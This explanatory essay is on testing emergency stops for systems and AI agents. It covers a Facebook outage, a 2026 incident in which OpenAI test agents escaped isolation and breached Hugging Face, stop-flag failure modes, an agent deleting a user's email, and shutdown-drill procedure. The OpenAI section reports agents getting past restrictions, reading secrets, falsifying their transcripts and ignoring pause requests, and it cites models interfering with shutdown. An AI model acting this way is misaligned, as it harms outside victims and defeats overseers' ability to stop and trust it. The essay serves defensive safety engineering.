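In this case, the audit tool most resembles an untested kill switch because its bug was a hidden failure. Facebook declined to add to its post when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so it is not publicly known how long the bug had been there or whether anyone had tested for it. Engineers could run such a test safely by disconnecting the tool from the routers, submitting a harmful command, and checking that the tool rejects it.

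A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which browsers use to find its sites, withdraw from the internet's routing system when they can't reach a data centre. This makes sense when one location has a bad connection, because servers elsewhere can take over. But the safeguard had no separate rule for a failure that affected every location, so when they all lost contact at once on October 4, all the servers withdrew even though they were still running.

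Staff couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the backup network was down too. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate depended on DNS. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, where strict physical security delayed them. The routers inside were also deliberately hard to modify, even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

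By the time Facebook reconnected the backbone, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical equipment or crashed the services again. Engineers had often restored regions from a complete shutdown in the company's storm drills, and they used that experience to increase the load gradually. There were no further systemwide failures. Facebook credited the drills for this but admitted that it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

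The outage fits the case for drills well, since the practised part of the recovery went smoothly and the unpractised part was slow. But it is only one case, described by the company within a day of the outage, and nobody knows how the restart would have gone without the drills. Google had been running disaster tests for 19 years when a restart overloaded its database in June 2025, so a drill programme does not guarantee a smooth restart.

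Facebook had understandably not rehearsed the loss of its backbone, since a careless rehearsal could have caused the same outage. But it could have rehearsed its staff's response without touching the network, by taking away one team's usual tools and logins for an afternoon and timing how long the team needed to reach a router. Facebook argued that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That may be right, but the company had not measured how much slower the recovery would be.

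### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that drills find faults. When an exercise shows that only one person can find the emergency plan, nobody needs a control group to confirm it. But some of these faults might have been found with less effort. Netflix found several inconsistent time limits just by listing its services' settings on one screen, before running any experiment.

None of the company accounts, including Cloudflare's report on its April 2026 drill, compares companies or teams that drill with similar ones that don't, so they can't show that drills lead to fewer or shorter outages. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Google, where one person found the emergency plan in the first drill and more than 100 found it in the next, but the second group may have looked up the plan because they expected another drill. Dropbox's *That time we unplugged a data center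 to test our disaster readiness* reports a significant reduction in the company's recovery time objective, which is its target for restoring service, but a lower target is weaker evidence than a faster recovery from a real disaster.

Some evidence suggests that regular drills can still miss the kind of problem they are meant to find. In February 2017, a fault at Google logged millions of people out of their accounts. Walcer and colleagues recall that teams had expected to manage such an incident over Hangouts and Meet, two Google services that depended on those same accounts. DiRT had been exposing this kind of circular dependency for about a decade. There might have been many more such failures without it, but we can't tell from what has been published.

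Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Netflix's automated approach needed fewer people, since between one and four engineers built ChAP and its related tools over about three years. It also tested less, because injected errors don't imitate every real failure. In one experiment, Netflix's system coped well when a service returned errors. The experiment had not imitated the fault in a later incident, when that service's servers were missing from the directory other programs use to find them.

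Not everyone has accepted the method. Hochstein's slides quote a reviewer who rejected a proposed workshop for a 2016 software engineering conference because accepting it would amount to endorsing chaos engineering. The IEEE Computer Society quotes Netflix's team as advising that even engineers who can show a financial return must "tell a good story" to persuade their employers. Because adoption depends partly on persuasion, the method's spread is weak evidence that it works.

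A proper comparison would be feasible, though too large for most companies if it relied on counting real outages. Suppose that a team has one serious outage a year on average and that drills halve the number. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly

7.84 × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 47 teams

in each group for a year. Kill switches offer a quicker route, because a researcher can test them directly instead of waiting for emergencies. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.2 hidden failures a year, 18% of switches would be dead after a year without tests, compared with at most 2% of those tested monthly. About 50 switches in each group would be enough to detect that difference. A company with 100 stop flags could assign half of them at random to monthly drills and test them all at the end of the year.

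Such a trial would test the switch but not the judgement of the people who use it. Allspaw (Kitchen Soap, 2011) doubted that game days reproduce the mental strain of a real failure, in which engineers must make sense of something they have never seen. People in a drill usually know that somebody planned the fault and can reverse it. The staff at Knight Capital had no such assurance and had to work out what was happening while the losses grew.

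## OpenAI, 2026: deciding when to stop a running group of agents

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got past both restrictions. Staff had seen signs of this in late May, and two weeks before the breach they looked into an alert and advised that the test could go on. The incident shows how people decide whether to use a stop control when they don't yet know how serious the problem is, an uncertainty that is hard to reproduce in a drill.

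OpenAI published the dates in an August 2026 technical report. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

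### From the first warning to the breach

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared service to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
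| July 5 | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | They had closed the known route and rebuilt the service | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | They did not know that agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems | None |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual activity around the same service | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
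| July 20 | Evidence connected the agents to Hugging Face | They blocked ExploitGym from running at all and began wider containment |

Nobody at OpenAI ended the breach. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe how it grew and faded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the renewed evaluation. About 1,200 found a new message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Activity dropped after a large share of the runs ended early on July 12, but the investigators could not find out why so many ended together.

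Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened.

METR found that the agents used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to coordinate their work, and some refused to take part in the attack. But the agents' own stop signals were unreliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. Another agent paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, but it carried on when a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This supports the advice to put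 a kill switch outside the agents' reasoning.

### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by July 5, the internal team in late May and the responders on June 27. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response on July 5 did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. They treated the incident as a break-in to one service. If they had also known about the forbidden internet access in May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents themselves were safe to restart.

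On June 27, by contrast, the responders had much of the evidence in front of them, but they seem to have lacked a rule for when to stop. OpenAI has not explained the advice given that day or described the instructions its on-call staff were following. The company is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour people must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier instructions left a great deal to judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff "determined" that the evaluation need not stop, whereas OpenAI uses the word "advised", so it is unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run or were making a recommendation to somebody else.

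The advice is easier to understand because the agents were supposed to be doing a hacking test, where suspicious network activity is a weak signal. If staff stopped every run that showed it, they would never finish a test. Allspaw's warning about judging Knight Capital's staff with hindsight applies here too. But the responders had found agents communicating and moving through the network in ways the test was not meant to allow. A rule to pause any run in which an agent leaves its assigned environment, whatever its task, would have been easier to apply than a judgement about how suspicious the activity looked.

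The stop on July 5 failed for a different reason. It removed a tool the agents had misused but left the agents and their tasks unchanged. Engineers brought the rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. About 47 hours later, at 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the internet again by another route. The rebuild had wiped their old message board, but by that afternoon they had a new one.

OpenAI's later investigation helps explain why the behaviour returned. The research model was trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet. Some of that training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in their environment, so the model could bring the habit to a clean service. The evaluation also gave it the same reason to cheat as before. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of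 the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

A partial stop is reasonable when people know that the part they are turning off caused the problem. On July 5, the responders knew how the agents had taken over the service but not why they had tried. Keeping the evaluation off until someone could answer that question would have delayed OpenAI's research but would probably have prevented the breach four days after the restart.

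### What it took to stop the agents in July

On July 19, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stopped runs. During that time, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. A company whose agents can reach such credentials cannot assume its alarm will work when needed.

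OpenAI's report describes no case in which someone ordered a stop and the control failed to respond. The incident is therefore evidence about who may order a stop and how much evidence they need, but it does not show that unused stop flags decay. It also does not show that OpenAI's controls were quick, because the company gives the time when responders began stopping the runs but not the time when the last one ended.

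OpenAI is developing a tool that would let responders halt evaluations anywhere in the company by type of work, type of agent or task, which suggests that the existing controls made this difficult. The METR investigation shows why halting by task matters. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on July 10 and 11, when the message board was already active, so stopping only the agents running at a given moment would have left the next batch able to find the board. OpenAI had fully blocked new launches by July 20.

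Much of what the agents had made also remained after responders stopped the runs. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. More than seven hours after they began stopping the runs, they deleted one account that an agent had created on July 19. Such leftovers can be dangerous even when the agent that made them is gone. Earlier on July 19, agents running a different model had used material left by previous agents to regain administrator access.

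Finding every copy of the research model took longer still. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving its model family was shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on July 25. On July 29, ten days after the first stop, it found and shut down another saved version that had been handling little traffic. A low-traffic copy is easy to overlook because it produces few alerts and nobody complains when it is slow. People checking a shutdown therefore need a list of running copies taken directly from the computers, because reports from the teams responsible may leave some out.

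### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do when they are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) first described the new rule on August 18, and the technical report gives more detail. It works in four steps:

1. **Monitoring.** Automated monitors examine agents' actions and their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.
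2. **Notification.** OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying activity.
3. **Investigation.** The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. They may end the experiment at once.
4. **Pause.** If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

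The fourth step reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the evaluation continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody shows that the alert is false. A flag named `agent_may_run` works the same way, because the agent halts if the value is missing. The rule also protects engineers who pause an expensive experiment, because they no longer have to prove that the danger was real.

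If the July 19 alert had counted as severe and had immediately paged someone, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and five hours before responders began stopping the runs. However, the rule is tied to the new monitors of agents' reasoning and actions, while the alerts on June 27 and July 19 came from a separate cybersecurity tool. OpenAI does not say whether a severe alert from that tool triggers the same deadline.

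The rule also depends on responders knowing what to pause. The alert on July 19 concerned the shared service's accounts, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later. If responders cannot identify the source within 30 minutes, they must either pause a wide range of work or miss the deadline. The Google engineers who disabled all of their team's automation took the first option. Whether OpenAI's staff would do the same may depend on how much research they would interrupt, and the phrase "relevant activity" gives them little guidance.

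The rule would be sensible even if most severe alerts were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing time, while letting a real breach continue costs $5 million. Pausing then costs less on average if the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1%. But a hundred needless pauses a month would cost $5 million, and staff would start looking for quick reasons to call alerts false. OpenAI's August reports give no false-alarm rate, but they put the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the monitored models.

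The rule may also be too slow. It allows 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the investigation, so agents could act for about an hour after a monitor detected them, plus the time to carry out the stop. On July 11, agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, the company's credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. Because the rule allows 30 minutes for the notification, a team following it might not yet have been notified.

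For this reason, OpenAI wants the most severe alerts to trigger fully automatic shutdown. As a step towards that, it is working on a way to end evaluations when paged staff do not respond within a short period. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company described this work in a September 2 letter to two members of the US Congress, while one bill in Congress would let the government itself order a shutdown. When the letter was sent, people still had to carry out each stop. Automatic shutdown would remove that delay, but every false alarm would interrupt the agents immediately, so OpenAI will have to decide what level of certainty to require before a monitor can trigger a shutdown without human approval.

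### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI says that if its new monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often stated their plans openly in their reasoning and OpenAI was not running any such monitors on these evaluations.

But the claim rests on OpenAI's own reconstruction. For its investigation, the company made its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle behaviour nobody has seen before. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if people acted on it, and the breach happened two weeks after the June 27 alert.

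The monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. Both may be true if the agents changed only the version of events in their own transcripts. Anyone relying on the monitors would want an outside test of whether the logs were left unaltered.

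The METR and Redwood investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and July 13, but not OpenAI's response or planned repairs. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had about 1,300 transcripts. They did not see the company's report before publication, so they could not check its claims. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company remove non-public information. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser.

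A second review looked at the monitoring itself. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. They assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published a summary in October.

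None of this tests the 30-minute rule. A test would mean sending responders a realistic alert without warning and timing how long they took to pause a real run. The published reviews include no such exercise.

### The pauses from July to November

OpenAI has, however, carried out several large stops.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for very long tasks, some time before July | Limited access returned several weeks before July 20 |
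| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, immediately after the July incident | Case by case; a significant number of jobs were still paused on August 18 |
| Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |
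| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after another incident in September | October 1, with internet access barred |

The first pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop a model for this kind of behaviour before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose user had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The task's instructions were to post results on a public website. The model followed the task's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions so that it could post there. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

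OpenAI then paused access to the model and built a monitor that could interrupt a session and alert the user. Engineers tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company gives no counts, and the replays used only failures it already knew about. Still, OpenAI had a better basis for restarting than on July 7, because its engineers had tested the model's behaviour as well as repairing its environment.

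The September incident was smaller. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that training and internal use resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted less than a month. Neither report gives the time from the first alert to the stop, which would help show how well the new procedures work.

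This time OpenAI attacked the repaired environment before restarting training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI's strongest models looked for ways out and found previously unknown flaws, which engineers fixed before training resumed. In July, OpenAI had restarted two days after closing the one route it knew about. The new approach is much stronger, although OpenAI's own models may miss weaknesses that a later model can find.

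These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept delay and expense to stop its most advanced work. They are weaker evidence of how it would act in an emergency, because its leaders decide whether to halt training across the company and may have hours or days to do so. An engineer who receives a severe alert at night has half an hour to decide, and may have to interrupt a colleague's experiment without knowing whether anything is wrong.

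OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That would extend the logic of the 30-minute rule from single alerts to whole training runs, which would stop unless somebody could justify continuing them. OpenAI called such documentation an aim and said it was still working on a framework.

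OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. It was also holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's safety standards would take more time. OpenAI said that its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment. Those exercises test containment, so a stop order still needs its own test.

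## How a stop flag for an AI agent goes out of date

In this invented example, an online retailer's agent answers customers' emails and issues refunds. On launch day it has one tool for each job, and both tools read the flag `agent_may_run` before acting. Engineers set the flag to false, watch the agent halt and record that the test passed. Over the next year they give the agent more tools, longer sessions and helpers. Any of these changes can break the switch while the dashboard still shows it as normal.

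There is little public data on how often this happens. *AI Agent Kill Switches*, by Kelly, whose company sells controls for agents, cites a survey in which only 5% of security leaders felt confident they could contain a compromised agent. The survey measured confidence, not whether the switches worked. But the faults follow from how agent software works, and engineers can look for each of them in their own code.

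### Work that never reaches the check

In March, the retailer's marketing team asks for a tool that sends discount vouchers. The engineer who writes it doesn't know about the check in the other tools:

```
issue_refund(order, amount):
    if flags.read("agent_may_run") is not true: refuse
    payments.send(order, amount)

send_voucher(customer, amount):
    vouchers.send(customer, amount)
```

Setting the flag to false now stops refunds but not vouchers. A drill that tests only refunds will still pass. Similarly, Cloudflare had used its kill switch successfully before, but not on "execute" rules. The retailer could avoid this problem by checking the flag in the loop that passes actions to tools, so that the flag covers new tools automatically. That check would still miss tools that some model providers run on their own servers, such as web search, because those calls never pass through the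 customer's loop.

In June, the engineers let the agent hand long complaints to a helper agent, which runs as a separate program. The flag stops the main agent, but the helper finishes its complaint and may issue a refund. Kelly, drawing on advice from the AI monitoring company Arize, argues that the software running the agents must keep the list of helpers, because nobody can rely on a model to list them all while it is being shut down. But an upgrade may change how the software registers helpers, so that the stop routine no longer finds them.

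Scheduled jobs cause the same trouble later. If the agent has set up a job that emails customers at eight every morning, the server's scheduler will start it whether or not the agent is running. Agents can create such jobs and other programs without any engineer changing the code. OpenAI's responders, for example, had to shut down six programs that its agents had started. A company that schedules its drills by counting its engineers' changes, as the per-change failure model suggests, will therefore undercount the changes that can put a stop flag out of date.

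A stop flag can only stop code that reads it. *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* (Casalboni, 2026) concedes that a simple feature flag would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which had escaped through a weakness in the infrastructure. The concession is credible because Casalboni works for Unleash, which sells feature flag software.

### Old values and lost connections

Reading a flag over a network takes time, and an engineer who wants faster replies may move the check to the start of each session. This does little harm while sessions last a minute. A year later, the retailer's agent works through whole batches of email in 40-minute sessions, and a session that read "running" at the start will carry on to the end even if someone has since set the flag to "stopped". An automatic test will miss this fault if it sets the flag to "stopped" before starting an agent, because the agent doesn't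 start and the test passes. To find the fault, somebody has to change the flag during a session.

Even a program that checks its stop flag before every action may read an old value, because many programs keep a local copy of their flags and refresh it at intervals. Unleash, for instance, evaluates flags inside the customer's own environment, which Casalboni presents as a way to keep users' data private. Local copies are fast and keep the agent running through a short outage, but an order to stop has no effect until the next refresh. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* gives 60 seconds as a typical default interval and adds 30 to 60 seconds if there is a cache between the program and the flag service. These figures come from one blogger, and services differ, so a company has to find out the delay in its own setup.

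If the connection to the flag service fails, the agents stop receiving updates. For example, a change to the retailer's firewall might accidentally block the agents' servers from reaching the service. The agents keep the last value they received, which is almost certainly "running", or fall back on a default, which engineers may have changed to "running" to keep the agents working through outages. If an operator then presses the switch, the dashboard records "stopped" but the agents keep running.

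A maximum age for the local copy would limit the damage. If the agent stops whenever its copy is more than two minutes old, a blocked connection halts it and people soon notice. Kelly describes a related design in which the agent must send a signal at regular intervals and is shut down if it misses one. But an agent that is sending wrong refunds over a good connection will keep signalling normally, so somebody still has to order it to stop.

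### How many actions follow the order

Suppose 40 sessions are running when an operator orders them to stop, and each makes three changes a minute to customers' records. For every minute the sessions are late in checking the stop flag, they make another 120 changes.

If the sessions read the flag only when they start, and have 20 minutes left on average, the number of changes after the order is

40 × 3 × 20 = 2,400

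If they check before every call and refresh their copy every 30 seconds, the order arrives on average halfway between two refreshes. The agents then run for another 15 seconds, or a quarter of a minute:

40 × 3 × 0.25 = 30

In the worst case the order comes just after a refresh, and 60 changes follow. The table adds two less favourable arrangements.

| How sessions get the flag's value | Average changes after the order | Worst case |
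|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start of a 40-minute session | 2,400 | 4,800, if all the sessions have just begun |
| Before every call, from a copy refreshed every 30 seconds | 30 | 60 |
| Before every call, from a copy refreshed every 60 seconds, through a cache also refreshed every 60 seconds | 120 | 240 |
| Before every call, but with no connection and "running" as the default | 120 a minute until somebody notices | No limit |

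If a clerk needs five minutes to correct each change, 2,400 changes take 200 hours and 30 take two and a half. Moving the check from the start of the session to every call prevents 2,370 changes on average. Refreshing every second instead of every 30 seconds would prevent only another 29, so it makes sense to move the check first.

The people who order a stop can easily add more delay than the flag does. If the retailer's staff took 30 minutes to investigate an alert, as OpenAI's new rule allows, the agents would make 3,600 changes before anyone used the switch.

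Queued work needs a separate count. If each session has already placed five changes in another system's queue, 200 more changes will follow even if all the agents stop instantly. That is more than six times the average of 30, and a faster refresh would not reduce it. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction, staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, according to Gulf News. They also need a way to cancel it in the payment system and confirm the cancellation there, since a dashboard that lists every agent as idle does not show whether the payment was cancelled.

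Delays like those in the table also tend to grow. The blog tianpan.co notes that one team may add a cache to relieve the flag service while another adds automatic retries to the agent, and neither measures how its change affects the stopping time. The blog recommends making one team responsible for the total delay and writing the expected time into the emergency instructions. If the instructions say that agents should stop within 45 seconds, an operator who still sees activity after a minute knows to try something stronger rather than keep waiting for a switch that has failed.

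### Credentials that still work and owners who have left

Ending a program does not cancel the credentials it was using. At launch, the retailer's stop routine halts the agent and revokes its key to the payment service. In September, engineers connect a second payment service with its own key and forget to add that key to the routine. After a stop, a surviving helper or scheduled job can still send money through the second service. According to Kelly, a change in how a service issues its keys can also make the revocation request fail, and the error message may go to a log that nobody reads.

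The co-founder of a security firm argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that deployed agents act mainly through such keys and access grants. He recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential and keeping a list of every agent's owner, access and model. If revocation fails, a short-lived credential still expires soon. With a ten-minute lifetime, the 40 sessions would lose access after five minutes on average and make 600 more changes before then. That is too slow for the main stop, but agents have to renew these credentials all day, so a broken renewal system shows up quickly.

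The stop flag can also fail when staff change. Suppose only two people at the retailer have permission to change the flag. One leaves, and the IT department correctly closes her account. The other moves to a different department and forgets what the flag controls. When the agent goes wrong at three in the morning, the engineer on call can see the flag on the dashboard but doesn't have permission to change it. A drill would reveal this only if the engineer on call had to carry it out.

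### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop an AI agent from deleting messages in her email. The agent was OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, which she was running on a Mac mini, according to Gizmodo. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had handled a test inbox well for weeks. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but when she gave it access to her real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking.

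Yue messaged the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and she had to run to the computer. Gizmodo says that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says it deleted hundreds of emails. Both accounts rely on Yue's posts, which are good evidence that her remote stop failed but are not a technical investigation.

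Remotely, Yue could only send the agent messages, which the model might or might not act on. Nothing in the accounts suggests that she had a remote control that had once worked, so her stop was inadequate from the start rather than out of date. Kelly cites experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite instructions not to, though models varied widely. OpenClaw may not have been resisting Yue and may simply have continued with its task.

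The agent handled the test inbox well for weeks, which gave Yue reason to trust it with email. She had no cause to stop it during that time, so the stop went untested. A company that moves an agent from test accounts to real ones after a successful trial is in the same position unless it has also tried to stop the agent mid-task.

If her email provider let her revoke the agent's access from her phone, she might have been able to stop the deletions that way.

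### The advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says organisations must always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. It adds that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to quickly cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

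These two controls would deal with several of the retailer's faults. Without the model, neither the main agent nor its helper can choose another action, whatever the flag's local copy contains. The morning email job may be an ordinary script that doesn't need the model, but it does need the network, so cutting the network would stop the emails. Neither control would recall payments already in another company's queue. Cutting the network too early could even make those payments harder to cancel, because a stop routine on the agent's server could no longer send cancellations. The retailer should therefore be able to cancel queued work from a different machine.

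Turner reports that the NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, credentials that last no longer than necessary, and named people or groups responsible for its activity. A group is the safer choice, since it still exists after one member leaves. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, notes that separate identities let staff tell which agent has misbehaved and switch off only that one.

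The NCSC also warns against relying on instructions to the model. On a long task, an agent's software may compress the record of what has happened so far and lose an important constraint. This could explain how an agent might follow an order to confirm before acting when it works on a small test inbox, but not when it works on a large real one. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions but says organisations should combine them with technical controls. A program that blocks the deletion of an email until the user presses a button would not depend on the model's memory.

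Turner's account includes advice to regularly check the settings of an agent's sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. It doesn't mention a similar test of the emergency stop, although the network controls can go out of date just as a flag can. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the model runs inside the sandbox with no outside connection. If the retailer moved its agent to that level, an old emergency rule that blocked the outside model provider would run without an error but wouldn't stop the agent.

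## How to run a shutdown drill on an AI agent

A shutdown drill on an AI agent tests whether the person on call can end everything the agent has started, and how long that takes. The organisers give the agent harmless work and then alert the person on call, who uses the real stop control. Meanwhile, observers watch the systems the agent acts on, such as the bank or the mail server, instead of relying on the agent's dashboard.

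A full drill has seven steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, and prepare work that will do no harm if the stop fails.
2. Write down how long the stop should take.
3. Start the agent and wait until it has actions in progress, jobs in a queue and tasks with a helper agent.
4. Send a realistic alert to the person on call, who decides what to do and uses the real control.
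5. Check from outside the agent that its calls, credentials, delegated tasks and queued jobs have all ended.
6. Restart the agent on test work and compare its records with those of the outside systems before giving it real work.
7. Record the times and faults, repair the faults, and run the drill again.

The harmless work in a drill has to use the same tools as the real work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that on all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. In several of them, cancellation worked if the tool gave control back to the framework while waiting, but a tool that occupied its own thread kept running until it finished. A team that tests with a quick dummy tool could therefore record a pass even though its real payment tool would keep running after a stop.

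In the second step, the team predicts how long the stop will take and sets a limit on it. The team bases the prediction on the parts of the stop, such as the flag's refresh interval and the agent's longest call. The limit is the longest delay the company can accept, which depends on the agent's work. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on military AI, proposes that people must be able to interrupt a system within the time its mission requires. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers in July 2026. An hour would be far too long for an agent that sends payments every five minutes. If a stop takes 90 seconds when the team predicted 30 and allowed 120, it is fast enough for now, but the system has a delay the team didn't know about.

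### How to tell that an agent has stopped

Most signals of a successful stop cover only part of the agent's activity. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare several of them:

| Signal | What it shows | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A task service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted the request | The task and anything it started may continue |
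| The agent's process has ended | One program is no longer running | Other programs, queues and schedules may carry on |
| The issuer has revoked a credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Other systems may use a stored copy of the permission or finish work they had already accepted |

In one set of scripted tests, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing its authority stopped an action that the agent had already scheduled. The action failed only when the system receiving it also had a block in place.

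*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) follows an order to withdraw an agent's access through six stages. The issuer records the order, queues it and receives an acknowledgement. A receiving server stores it, and the gateways that control the agent's tools enforce it. The order reaches the last stage only when no further changes take effect. The researchers built this chain on 16 servers with eight gateways, then cut the connection between one receiving server and its four gateways. That server acknowledged and stored the order as usual, but its gateways let through all 112 of the calls sent to them, out of 225 in the whole test. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment does show that an agent can still have access after delivery of the order is confirmed.

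A second experiment used a working agent that could respond to events. When the shutdown order reached every gateway, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the connection cut, it made 344 calls over another 20 runs and changed files or database records 145 times. A drill should count changes in the systems the agent acts on, because neither a delivery receipt nor the agent's silence proves that the shutdown worked.

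Observers sometimes can't see part of the system, such as a supplier's queue, so Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped, and undetermined. They don't count an undetermined result as stopped just because a timeout has passed. The same rule suits a drill, and any blind spot the drill reveals is a fault to repair.

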